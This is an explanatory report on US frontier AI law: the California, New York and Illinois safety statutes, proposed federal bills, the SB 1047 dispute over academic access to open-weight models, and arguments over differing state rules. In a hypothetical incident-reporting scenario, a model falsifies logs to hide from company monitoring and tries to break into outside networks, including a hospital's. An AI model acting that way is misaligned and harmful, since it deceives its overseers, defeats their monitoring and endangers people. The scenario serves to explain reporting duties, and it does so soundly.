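# Congress, Frontier AI Legislation and State AI Laws

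## Frontier AI bills in Congress and the laws states have already passed

Frontier AI legislation in the United States concerns the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. It mainly addresses the risk that one of these systems contributes to a disaster, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by carrying out a large cyberattack on its own. Both Congress and the states can legislate on this, so members of Congress who want a national rule have to decide what it should require and whether it should preempt, or override, state laws.

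As of early December 2026, California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier safety laws, though only California's is in force. Congress has not enacted one. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by September, some meant to regulate the industry and others to help it grow. Proposals aimed at frontier developers include the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate on November 3 and take control in January 2027 (Miller, 2026, *Balance of power latest*). Donald Trump, a Republican, remains president for two more years.

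### What counts as a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at the leading edge of what developers can build. All three states define the term with the same test, which a company can apply to itself. Under that test, a frontier model is a "foundation model" (a model with broad training data, a general design and the capacity to serve many different tasks) whose training has taken more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any computing the developer adds later, such as for fine-tuning (further training for particular uses) or reinforcement learning (training by reward).

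An operation here is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A processor that performs 10^15 of them a second would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to reach the threshold. Ten thousand such processors running continuously would need about 116 days. The threshold is meant to cover only the few organizations that can afford that much computing.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the first of the three laws, partly explains why a law would count computation when the concern is what a model can do. It orders the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and look for a test that developers can apply before training starts, that is simple, and that outsiders can verify. Computation does well on the first two criteria, because a company plans and pays for its computing before a run begins but learns what the model can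 do only afterward. It does less well on the third, since outsiders usually have to estimate the figure.

The test is weak because it measures the computing used to train a model rather than what the model can do. A developer with more efficient methods can match its rivals' models while staying under 10^26 operations, and the frontier duties would then not apply to its model. California's legislators acknowledged a version of this problem in their findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The first yearly review of the definitions is due by January 1, 2027.

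All three laws set a second threshold, based on revenue. They classify a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, and they apply the heavier duties only to large developers.

Some frontier developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with suitable hardware can run, study and modify these open-weight models, and the developer cannot take them back. None of the three state laws mentions open-weight models by name, but publishing the weights very likely counts as deployment, since the laws define "deploy" as making a model available to third parties for use, modification or copying. The developer would then have to publish the same report as for any other release. Someone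 who downloads such a model and trains it a little further probably does not become a frontier developer, because the definitions depend on how much computing power that person uses.

### How a federal bill becomes law

Many proposals begin as discussion drafts, bill text that sponsors release for comment before formally introducing it. A draft has no bill number, and neither chamber can pass it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in early June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described it as one of a growing number of AI frameworks on Capitol Hill. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington research group, reports in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that the sponsors presented the draft as the start of a conversation.

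Once a member introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to one or more committees with authority over the subject. A committee can hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send it to the full chamber. It can also take no action, which is how most bills end. Both chambers pass bills by simple majority, but senators can prolong debate indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 vote to end it, so a contested bill in practice needs 60 votes in the Senate. Both chambers must approve the same text before it goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber.

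Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) reported that, in the early hours of November 4, the Democrats had 220 House seats and 53 Senate seats, including two independents, with some races still open. On that count, the party would need seven Republican senators to end debate on a bill, and 14 Republican senators and 70 Republican representatives to override a veto if every member voted.

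Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, starts from the same obstacle. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and argues that because the administration wants light regulation, only a light bill is likely to survive. He also prefers a light bill, but regardless of anyone's preferences, any frontier bill in the next two years will need either the president's signature or a large number of Republican votes.

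A bill that has not passed when a Congress ends in early January expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

Members of Congress can avoid a stand-alone vote on a proposal by attaching it to an unrelated bill that has to pass, or nearly has to, because it funds the government or authorizes the military. A president who dislikes one provision must then accept it or veto the whole package. Budget reconciliation bills can also pass the Senate without the 60 votes, though the rules restrict them to budgetary matters. An attached proposal can still be removed by amendment on the floor. In 2025 supporters of a moratorium that would have broadly stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years put it into a reconciliation bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to take it out, as the Future of Privacy Forum recounts.

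### The three state laws

California was the first state to pass a frontier AI law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a group of experts to develop a policy framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). He signed its successor, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

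Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025, on terms that rewrote much of the legislature's original bill. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) found that these changes brought it closer to the California law. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. At the signing, Governor JB Pritzker said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" and blamed industry influence for their inaction, the Daily Herald reported.

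All three laws deal with catastrophic risk, and they define it in almost the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the things on a short list:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
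- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The laws also do not cover the risk from information that is already public elsewhere in much the same form.

The details below come from SB 53, from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, and from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

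| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but January 1, 2028 for the safety framework and audits |
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for large ones | The same, with an exemption for academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities | The same as California |
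| Safety framework | Large developers publish one, follow it and review it yearly | The same | The same |
| Report on each new model | All frontier developers publish basic facts; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | The same | The same, with the summaries in machine-readable form |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
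| Who receives ordinary incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, for large developers |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
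| Who sues for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

The safety framework is the main requirement. A large developer must explain how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it takes those decisions and measures into account before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights, the developer's response to incidents, and the risk that a model in internal use gets around the company's oversight. New York's law requires a description "in detail," a phrase that the California and Illinois laws do not use.

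Under the state laws, each company writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds, and failing to comply with that framework is a violation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. That is a fair argument, but a company with a vague framework runs less legal risk than one with a strict framework, and a company can drop an inconvenient commitment if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The laws do forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

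Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. But the main penalty clause in each law applies only to large developers, so a company under the revenue threshold risks less by ignoring these duties.

New York and Illinois require large developers to file a statement of their ownership and contacts and to share the cost of running the program, with a fine of $1,000 a day for failing to file. California has no such requirement. California and Illinois protect employees from retaliation for reporting dangers and make large developers set up an anonymous internal channel, while the amended New York act has no equivalent section. New York's regulator can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. California and Illinois also preempt local law by barring their cities and counties from regulating in this area.

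*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, describes an emerging "patchwork," the critics' usual word for AI rules that differ between states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) instead emphasizes that the three states share one template. The texts support Davis Wright Tremaine on definitions, frameworks and model reports, and a company could write one set of documents for all three states. The requirements do differ on incident reporting, registration and audits.

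### The Illinois audit

Only Illinois requires an outside audit. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the result.

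The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may impose security measures, such as on-site review or limits on copying and note-taking. The auditor's report states whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General.

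The auditor checks whether a company complies with the Illinois rules on frameworks, model reports and truthful statements. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough, so a company could pass the audit by following weak commitments. The Great American AI Act would go further. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, its draft text would have federally licensed bodies, called independent verification organizations, assess whether a developer's measures are adequate to address catastrophic risk.

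### When a state accepts a federal rule instead

All three laws have a clause that lets a developer satisfy state requirements by complying with a federal rule, but the clauses differ considerably in scope.

California's provision for deferring to federal rules covers only incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and if it is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated federal standard, the state treats it as complying with California's reporting requirement for as long as it does so. A breach of the federal standard is then also a breach of California law. Developers must still publish a framework and model reports.

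New York's version works in much the same way, except that the developer must send the state a copy of each report at the same time as it sends the report to federal authorities. In Illinois, the federal rule can substitute for the whole act, and the state agency "shall" designate one that qualifies, whereas the other two states' laws use "may." The conditions in Illinois are also stricter, because the federal rule must address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways and require independent audits at least comparable to the state's own.

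Unlike preemption, these clauses leave the decision to the state, and that decision would depend on the details of the federal bill. The draft Great American AI Act would give developers 15 days to report an incident to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. California could readily accept that because its own deadline is also 15 days. New York and Illinois set a 72-hour deadline, so they would have trouble calling the federal rule equivalent. The states might never have to decide, because the draft would also suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate model development.

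### One incident, three sets of reports

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue offers a frontier model in all three states and also uses it to write its own software. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, its engineers discover that the model has been falsifying logs to hide its actions from company monitoring. The hidden actions include attempts to break into outside computer networks. Nobody had set this up as a test, and the staff conclude that the behavior shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

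In all three states, it is a critical safety incident when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, even if no one is hurt. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and must demonstrate increased catastrophic risk. Theft of a model's weights, however, is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The federal draft does not require actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but it leaves out deception by the model.

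The New York and Illinois reports are due first. Both states give the company 72 hours from when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If Monday morning's discovery was enough, both reports are due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4. The New York report goes to the office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the Illinois report goes to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. California allows 15 days from discovery, so the Office of Emergency Services must have the company's report by March 16.

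The reports can be short. Each gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a plain statement of what happened. In California and New York, companies must also report whether the incident involved internal use of the model, and the Illinois reporting form must include the same question. The company can amend its report as it learns more, which is useful when the deadline falls before the investigation is finished.

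Now suppose that at 6 p.m. on Tuesday the engineers find that one of the networks belongs to a hospital and that patients' lives are in immediate danger. All three laws give the company 24 hours, until 6 p.m. on Wednesday, to tell an appropriate authority. Depending on the incident, that could be the police or a public safety agency, and it need not be the office that takes the ordinary reports. The laws do not clearly state that this warning replaces those reports, so a careful company would still file them in New York and Illinois by Thursday.

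If the company reported to no one, each Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for a first violation. For a second violation, the maximum would rise to $3 million in New York and Illinois but stay at $1 million in California. If the engineers had made their discovery in December 2026, the company would have had to report only to California. If the model had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, no state would have required a report, although California and Illinois encourage developers to send one.

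The company would also have to send all three states a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use that it made after the incident. Large developers normally send these summaries every three months. If the company tightened its safety framework in response, the California and New York laws would require it to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

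If the company did not disclose the incident itself, the public would learn of it much later. Each state's public records law exempts incident reports from disclosure, and the states publish only a yearly summary of anonymous, aggregated information. An incident from March 2027 could appear in the California and New York summaries due in January 2028. Illinois does not have to produce its first summary until January 1, 2029, 22 months after the engineers found the falsified logs.

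## Why members of Congress said a state bill could harm university research

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, was stricter than any of the three that states have since enacted. It could have made a developer pay for a catastrophe that someone else caused with its model. Several California Democrats in the US House publicly asked the state to abandon the bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Opponents argued, among other things, that university researchers would lose access to the models they study.

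### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill. It covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues wrote in *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* that no model then in existence was that large.

The developer of such a model had to write a safety and security protocol before training it, then assess its risks and put safeguards in place before releasing it. The bill also prohibited releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to a California State Assembly committee. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explains that developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year, publish a redacted version of the protocol and be able to shut down every copy of the model under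 their control.

Russell and colleagues list the conditions for holding a developer financially responsible. The model must have caused or materially enabled mass casualties or $500 million in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or something equally grave. The same harm must not have been possible with a search engine or a weaker model. The developer must also have failed to take reasonable care, the ordinary test for negligence.

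Wiener changed the bill several times. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* describes an amendment that removed liability under the bill for anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning an existing model. In mid-August, Wiener accepted further changes that the AI company Anthropic had suggested, including one that let the attorney general sue only after harm had occurred or when public safety was in imminent danger.

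### The letters from Congress and the veto

Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, then the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7, 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She argued that the bill relied on badly underdeveloped tests and standards, and that it concentrated on hypothetical disasters while discrimination, misinformation and nonconsensual deepfakes were already hurting people. She also predicted that developers would stop releasing open models.

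On August 15 Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa urged Newsom to veto the bill. They wrote that it would create "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit," according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). The next day former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" in *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* (2024).

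After the bill was amended in mid-August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Speaker of the state Assembly on August 19 that it was better but still should not pass. They noted that they had defended California's privacy and clean-air rules against federal preemption, but said that in this case the state should defer to Congress. Wiener (2024) had already answered that point in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, his reply to Lofgren's first letter, where he wrote that Congress had passed no major technology law since the days of floppy disks, apart from the TikTok ban.

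Lofgren's letters focus on small companies and the benefits of "open science," and do not make a separate argument about universities. That argument came mainly from Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, in a Fortune commentary that Pelosi recommended to her readers. TechCrunch reported that Pelosi also wanted legislation that would help academia and small entrepreneurs, rather than big technology companies, dominate the field.

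The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In the passages that Roll Call quotes, he objected that the bill applied strict standards to any large system, even for basic functions, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were based in California. He did not mention universities in those passages, and a law based on his main objection might suit them less well than SB 1047. If the rules depended on how people use a system, they could cover a small model that a university lab had built for a hospital, which SB 1047 would not have covered.

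In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren welcomed the veto and said the federal government should handle the issue.

### Do academics depend on open-weight models?

Academic researchers often have to inspect a model's weights and internal calculations to find out how it produces an answer, and companies that only sell access do not normally allow this. Researchers can do this with an open-weight model. They can also retrain it, remove its safeguards to see what happens, or rerun an experiment years later on exactly the same system.

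Li argued that computer science students learn from open-weight models and that universities already have far less data and computing power than large companies. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, opposed the bill and quoted her warning of a "death knell" for academic AI. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, written about an earlier version of the bill, added that AI safety research had relied heavily on open models.

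The bill's scientific supporters largely accepted this. Russell and colleagues wrote that many of them worked with both open and closed models every day, and that open models helped them do certain kinds of research.

They could still disagree about which models researchers need. The R Street letter conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but predicted that open models near the frontier would gradually disappear. Older models would be good enough for most teaching and much basic research, but they would be a poor substitute for anyone studying dangers that appear only in the most capable systems, and a worse one each year as the frontier advanced.

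### Would liability stop companies from publishing weights?

Lofgren thought that a company liable for other people's misuse of its model would stop releasing models openly. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that a developer could run all the proper safety tests and still be liable after someone else modified its model. Mozilla had also raised the issue with Wiener directly. In a joint letter, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) supported responsible AI development but asked for changes so the bill would not harm the open-source community.

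Lofgren and Li also objected to the shutdown requirement. Lofgren wrote that no entrepreneur would build on a model that its developer could switch off at any time, and Li expected a "kill switch" to discourage students and researchers. Wiener had the stronger argument, replying that the duty applied only while the developer possessed the model and ended once the developer released the weights. An analysis for the California State Assembly likewise said that models downloaded by open-source users would contain no permanent kill switch.

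The bill's supporters had a good but less complete answer on liability. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, stressed that the bill did not impose strict liability, which would have held companies liable however careful they had been. Brookings pointed out that existing law already required AI developers to take reasonable care, so the bill mostly clarified what that meant. A company that tested a model properly and took sensible precautions would have had a defense even if a criminal later misused the model.

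Reasonable care is hard to define for open weights. A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse, close accounts and correct faults after release. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy, and whoever has the copy can train the safeguards away at modest cost. A court might decide that careful testing was enough, or that a careful developer would not have published such a capable model. A company's lawyers could not have been sure in advance how a court would rule, so their safest advice would often have been not to publish.

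The $10 million fine-tuning rule made this problem worse for companies that publish weights. It protected a university lab or start-up that spent less than $10 million modifying a model, but the original developer could still be responsible for the modified copy. So this amendment did not remove Lofgren's reason for expecting fewer open releases.

Russell and colleagues wrote that liability would encourage companies to withhold model weights where the risks were "real and unreasonable," and that this would not be a bad thing, since nobody can take weights back after publishing them. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about how many releases the bill would prevent and how dangerous those models would have been.

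There was little evidence on either point. Lofgren cited Meta, which published the most widely used American open models at the time and had recently decided not to release a new set of models in Europe because of the rules there. That decision shows that regulation can affect a release, but Meta withheld the models from only one market. Liability of the kind in SB 1047 would have had to lead it to withhold them everywhere.

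She also cited a July 2024 report from the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advised the government to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them for now. Her view that the worst risks were hypothetical was easier to defend then than it is now. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities, led senior Trump administration officials to take such risks more seriously. Mythos is not an open-weight model, so it does not show that open releases are dangerous today, but it does make it harder to dismiss the possibility that a future one could be.

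### Would research and teaching have suffered?

If companies had stopped publishing their best models, academics would have had to pay for access on the companies' terms, work with older models or train their own. Li's prediction of harm follows fairly directly from this, although she did not estimate how large the harm would be.

Another of Lofgren and Eshoo's arguments weakened this one. They wrote that California could not stop people in other states from publishing modified models, which Californians could then download. If so, California's researchers could download them too. The members could still argue that the bill would reduce the overall supply of open models, but the more easily Californians could get models from other states, the less the bill could harm research.

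Replying on a different point, Wiener wrote that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based, so a developer could not escape it by moving. But this also meant that any deterrent effect on open releases would have reached nearly every large American developer and affected researchers across the country.

Supporters also expected some benefits for research. Russell and colleagues thought liability would lead companies to work harder on methods for testing models and reducing their risks. Lofgren supported the bill's proposal for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but she and Eshoo complained that its funding was unclear. By late August, amendments had reduced CalCompute to a feasibility study, according to R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. Researchers therefore could not have counted on it to make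 up for lost models.

### What a covered model would cost a university

A rough calculation shows how unlikely it was that SB 1047 would regulate a university directly. Suppose that a university rents AI chips at $2 an hour each, and that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. That is about 40 percent of the peak speed of a leading chip from 2024, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Reaching the threshold would then take:

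10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours.

The run would take about eight years on 1,000 chips, which would be a large cluster for a university, and about 80 years on 100 chips. Renting the chips would cost roughly $140 million in either case, not including staff, data or failed attempts.

Modifying a model is much cheaper, but the $10 million allowance was generous too. At the same price, $10 million buys five million chip-hours, enough to run 1,000 chips for about seven months. Most academic fine-tuning projects use a tiny fraction of that.

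Wiener and his supporters were therefore right that the bill's duties would fall on very few organizations and were unlikely to fall on universities. This does not rebut Li's argument, which depended on how Meta and similar companies would react to the bill, not on whether it covered universities.

The $100 million condition would also have exempted more models over time as the price of computing fell. Below about $1.44 per chip-hour, the same 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million, so the bill would not have covered the model.

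### How later laws treat universities

SB 53 dropped the part of SB 1047 that worried open-source developers most, which was liability for harm that someone else does with a model. It instead penalizes companies for failing to publish documents, report incidents or follow a safety framework, and the New York and Illinois laws do the same. Because a company that publishes model weights doesn't become newly liable for what others do with them, the research argument against SB 1047 is much weaker against these later laws.

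The newer laws could affect universities more in one respect, though, because they have no $100 million condition. If the cost of computing fell to a tenth of the figure above, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $14 million. A wealthy university or a group of universities might be able to afford that, and SB 53 would then apply to them.

The table shows how each text would affect a university. The last row uses the July 22 version of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

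| | If the university trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | If it modifies a frontier model it has downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | All the bill's duties, if training also cost over $100 million | No liability if it spends less than $10 million |
| SB 53, California | Model reports and incident reports, with heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Probably nothing, unless its own training passes 10^26 operations |
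| RAISE Act, New York | Exempt for academic research, if it is an accredited New York institution; otherwise much as in California | The same exemption; otherwise probably nothing |
| SB 315, Illinois | As in California, plus a yearly audit from 2028 if revenue exceeds $500 million | Probably nothing |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Model reports and incident reports, with heavier duties only if AI spending reaches $1 billion over three years | Probably nothing in ordinary circumstances |

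The revenue test in the state laws was meant to spare small developers, but it is poorly suited to universities. A major research university can take in several billion dollars a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. If that money counts as revenue, a university that trained one frontier model would have the same duties as a large AI company, while a start-up with a much bigger AI budget might have fewer.

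The amended RAISE Act still exempts New York's academic institutions, so they avoid the problem. The exemption would not cover a university elsewhere that offered a frontier model to New Yorkers, or a company that grew out of a New York lab.

The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for universities or open-weight models. It relies on developer size instead. It would treat a rich university with a modest AI program more sensibly than the state laws do, because its test for a large developer includes spending on AI as well as revenue. But even the smallest frontier developer would have to publish a report when it deployed a model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately. The main penalties in the state laws apply only to large developers.

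Two provisions would help academics. Sharing a model with outsiders mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment, so a university could invite other labs to test a model before publishing a report. The Commerce Department could also raise, but not lower, the 10^26 threshold as training became cheaper.

The FRONTIER Act is less clear about modified models. Like the state laws, it counts fine-tuning toward the 10^26 total, so under a strict reading, a lab could become a frontier developer after a few days of training on a downloaded model. The text probably doesn't mean this, but it lacks an explicit threshold like the $10 million one in SB 1047.

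The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model in an emergency. The order would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acted with the developer, and by default it would cover modified versions of the model. A lab that had downloaded the weights independently would probably not be bound, but a cautious university might well stop its experiments anyway, because the penalties can reach $10 million a day.

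### Public computing for researchers

Members of Congress have also tried to help academic AI researchers get more computing power. The main proposal is the National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR, a shared service that would offer computing, data and AI models to researchers who cannot afford their own. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which Lofgren and Eshoo helped write, set up a task force to plan it. In January 2023 the task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic research, began a pilot a year later with computing from other federal agencies and companies.

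Spending the whole recommended budget on chips at $2 an hour would buy about 217 million chip-hours a year, enough for three training runs of 10^26 operations. But the budget would also have to pay for data and staff, and researchers across the country would share the computing. It could support many experiments on existing models, but it could not replace the frontier models that companies publish, so it would only partly make up for the loss that Li feared.

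The CREATE AI Act would give the resource a permanent basis in law. Eshoo introduced it in the House in 2023, the year before she signed the letter to Newsom. Jay Obernolte, later a sponsor of the Great American AI Act, reintroduced it in 2025 with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. Unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again. Even if it passes, the resource would depend on annual funding from Congress.

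California has a smaller project of its own, CalCompute, which SB 53 revived. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener describes it as a public cloud computing cluster for start-ups and researchers. The law only directs a group of experts to design the cluster, and that work depends on funding from the legislature.

In The Great American AI Act, Bullock notes that the federal discussion draft has a section establishing a National AI Research Resource, which indicates that Congress had not yet created a permanent one by June 2026. The draft also includes a three-year suspension of state laws on model development. Congress could fund public computing without suspending any state law.

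## National competitiveness and the cost of differing state rules

Members of Congress also argue that American companies will lose ground to China if they have to follow different AI rules in every state. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told an Axios conference that the country could not win the race with "50 contradictory standards in 50 states," as quoted in PolitiQuote's *There is no way for AI to develop reasonably*. He expected cities to add their own rules.

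Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Scott Peters (D-CA) use a milder version of the argument to support the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced with four other members in July 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Obernolte as saying that regulation had to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation." Peters welcomed uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork." Obernolte and Peters would impose federal safety duties, whereas Cruz tried in 2025 to block state AI regulation without first putting a federal rule in place.

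The argument has four premises:

1. States will adopt AI rules that conflict with one another.
2. Complying with those rules costs developers a lot.
3. The cost slows American developers relative to Chinese ones.
4. One national rule would cost less.

Most of the evidence supporters cite concerns other kinds of AI law, such as rules on hiring. Supporters have very little evidence that connects state frontier laws to the race with China.

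### How many AI laws states have passed

Supporters of preemption often cite the number of bills in state legislatures. As White House AI czar, David Sacks mentioned 1,200 bills and said that fifty states were going in fifty directions, according to *Patchwork or Consensus* by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. The institute replied that few of these bills pass and even fewer regulate AI companies.

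MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from a firm that tracks state legislation, gives these figures for 2025:

| State AI legislation in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Bills introduced | 1,208 |
| Laws enacted | 144 |
| Laws restricting deepfakes | 67 |
| Laws with specific duties for private developers or users of AI | 28 |
| Frontier safety laws | 2 |

About one in 600 of the AI bills MultiState counted became a frontier safety law. MultiState defines AI bills broadly. Its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) explains that the count includes bills on study groups, driverless cars and facial recognition, and that it counts a bill twice when a state such as New York introduces the same text in each chamber.

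Narrower definitions give much lower totals. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 589 bills aimed at the private sector that year, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted 210 that could affect how companies develop or use AI, and classified about six of those (2.9 percent) as frontier or foundation model bills.

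State legislators introduced even more bills in 2026. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up advocacy group Engine, reports more than 1,500 bills in 45 states. But *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 109 new AI laws by July 1, down from 121 at the same point in 2025. Illinois enacted its frontier law on July 6, after the period this count covers. Connecticut adopted only whistleblower protections for employees of frontier developers.

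Outside frontier model regulation, state AI laws differ, and increasingly so. For example, Brennen found 14 new laws on companion chatbots, with different rules on age checks and parental supervision. A company that offers such a chatbot nationwide has more reason to complain about differing state rules than a company that trains frontier models.

### Duplicated, different and contradictory duties

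Critics use "patchwork" to describe three situations that impose very different costs. In one, several states impose the same duty. For example, all three frontier laws require a safety framework, which a company can write and publish once.

States can also set different duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) contrasts California's 15-day reporting deadline with New York's 72-hour deadline. A company can comply with both by always reporting within 72 hours, but it then gives up the extra time that California allows.

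Two duties are contradictory only if obeying one means breaking the other, as would happen if one state ordered developers to publish their full test results on biological weapons and another banned publication. The three frontier laws do not appear to conflict in this way. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls their definitions, requirements and enforcement nearly identical, so Cruz's phrase "contradictory standards" does not describe them.

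The similarity extends abroad. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine sets of rules. Six are state bills, including some that failed or are still pending. The others are the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the voluntary commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine include the same four measures:

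- a written safety framework;
- publication of that framework, often with redactions;
- an assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities;
- steps to reduce the risks found.

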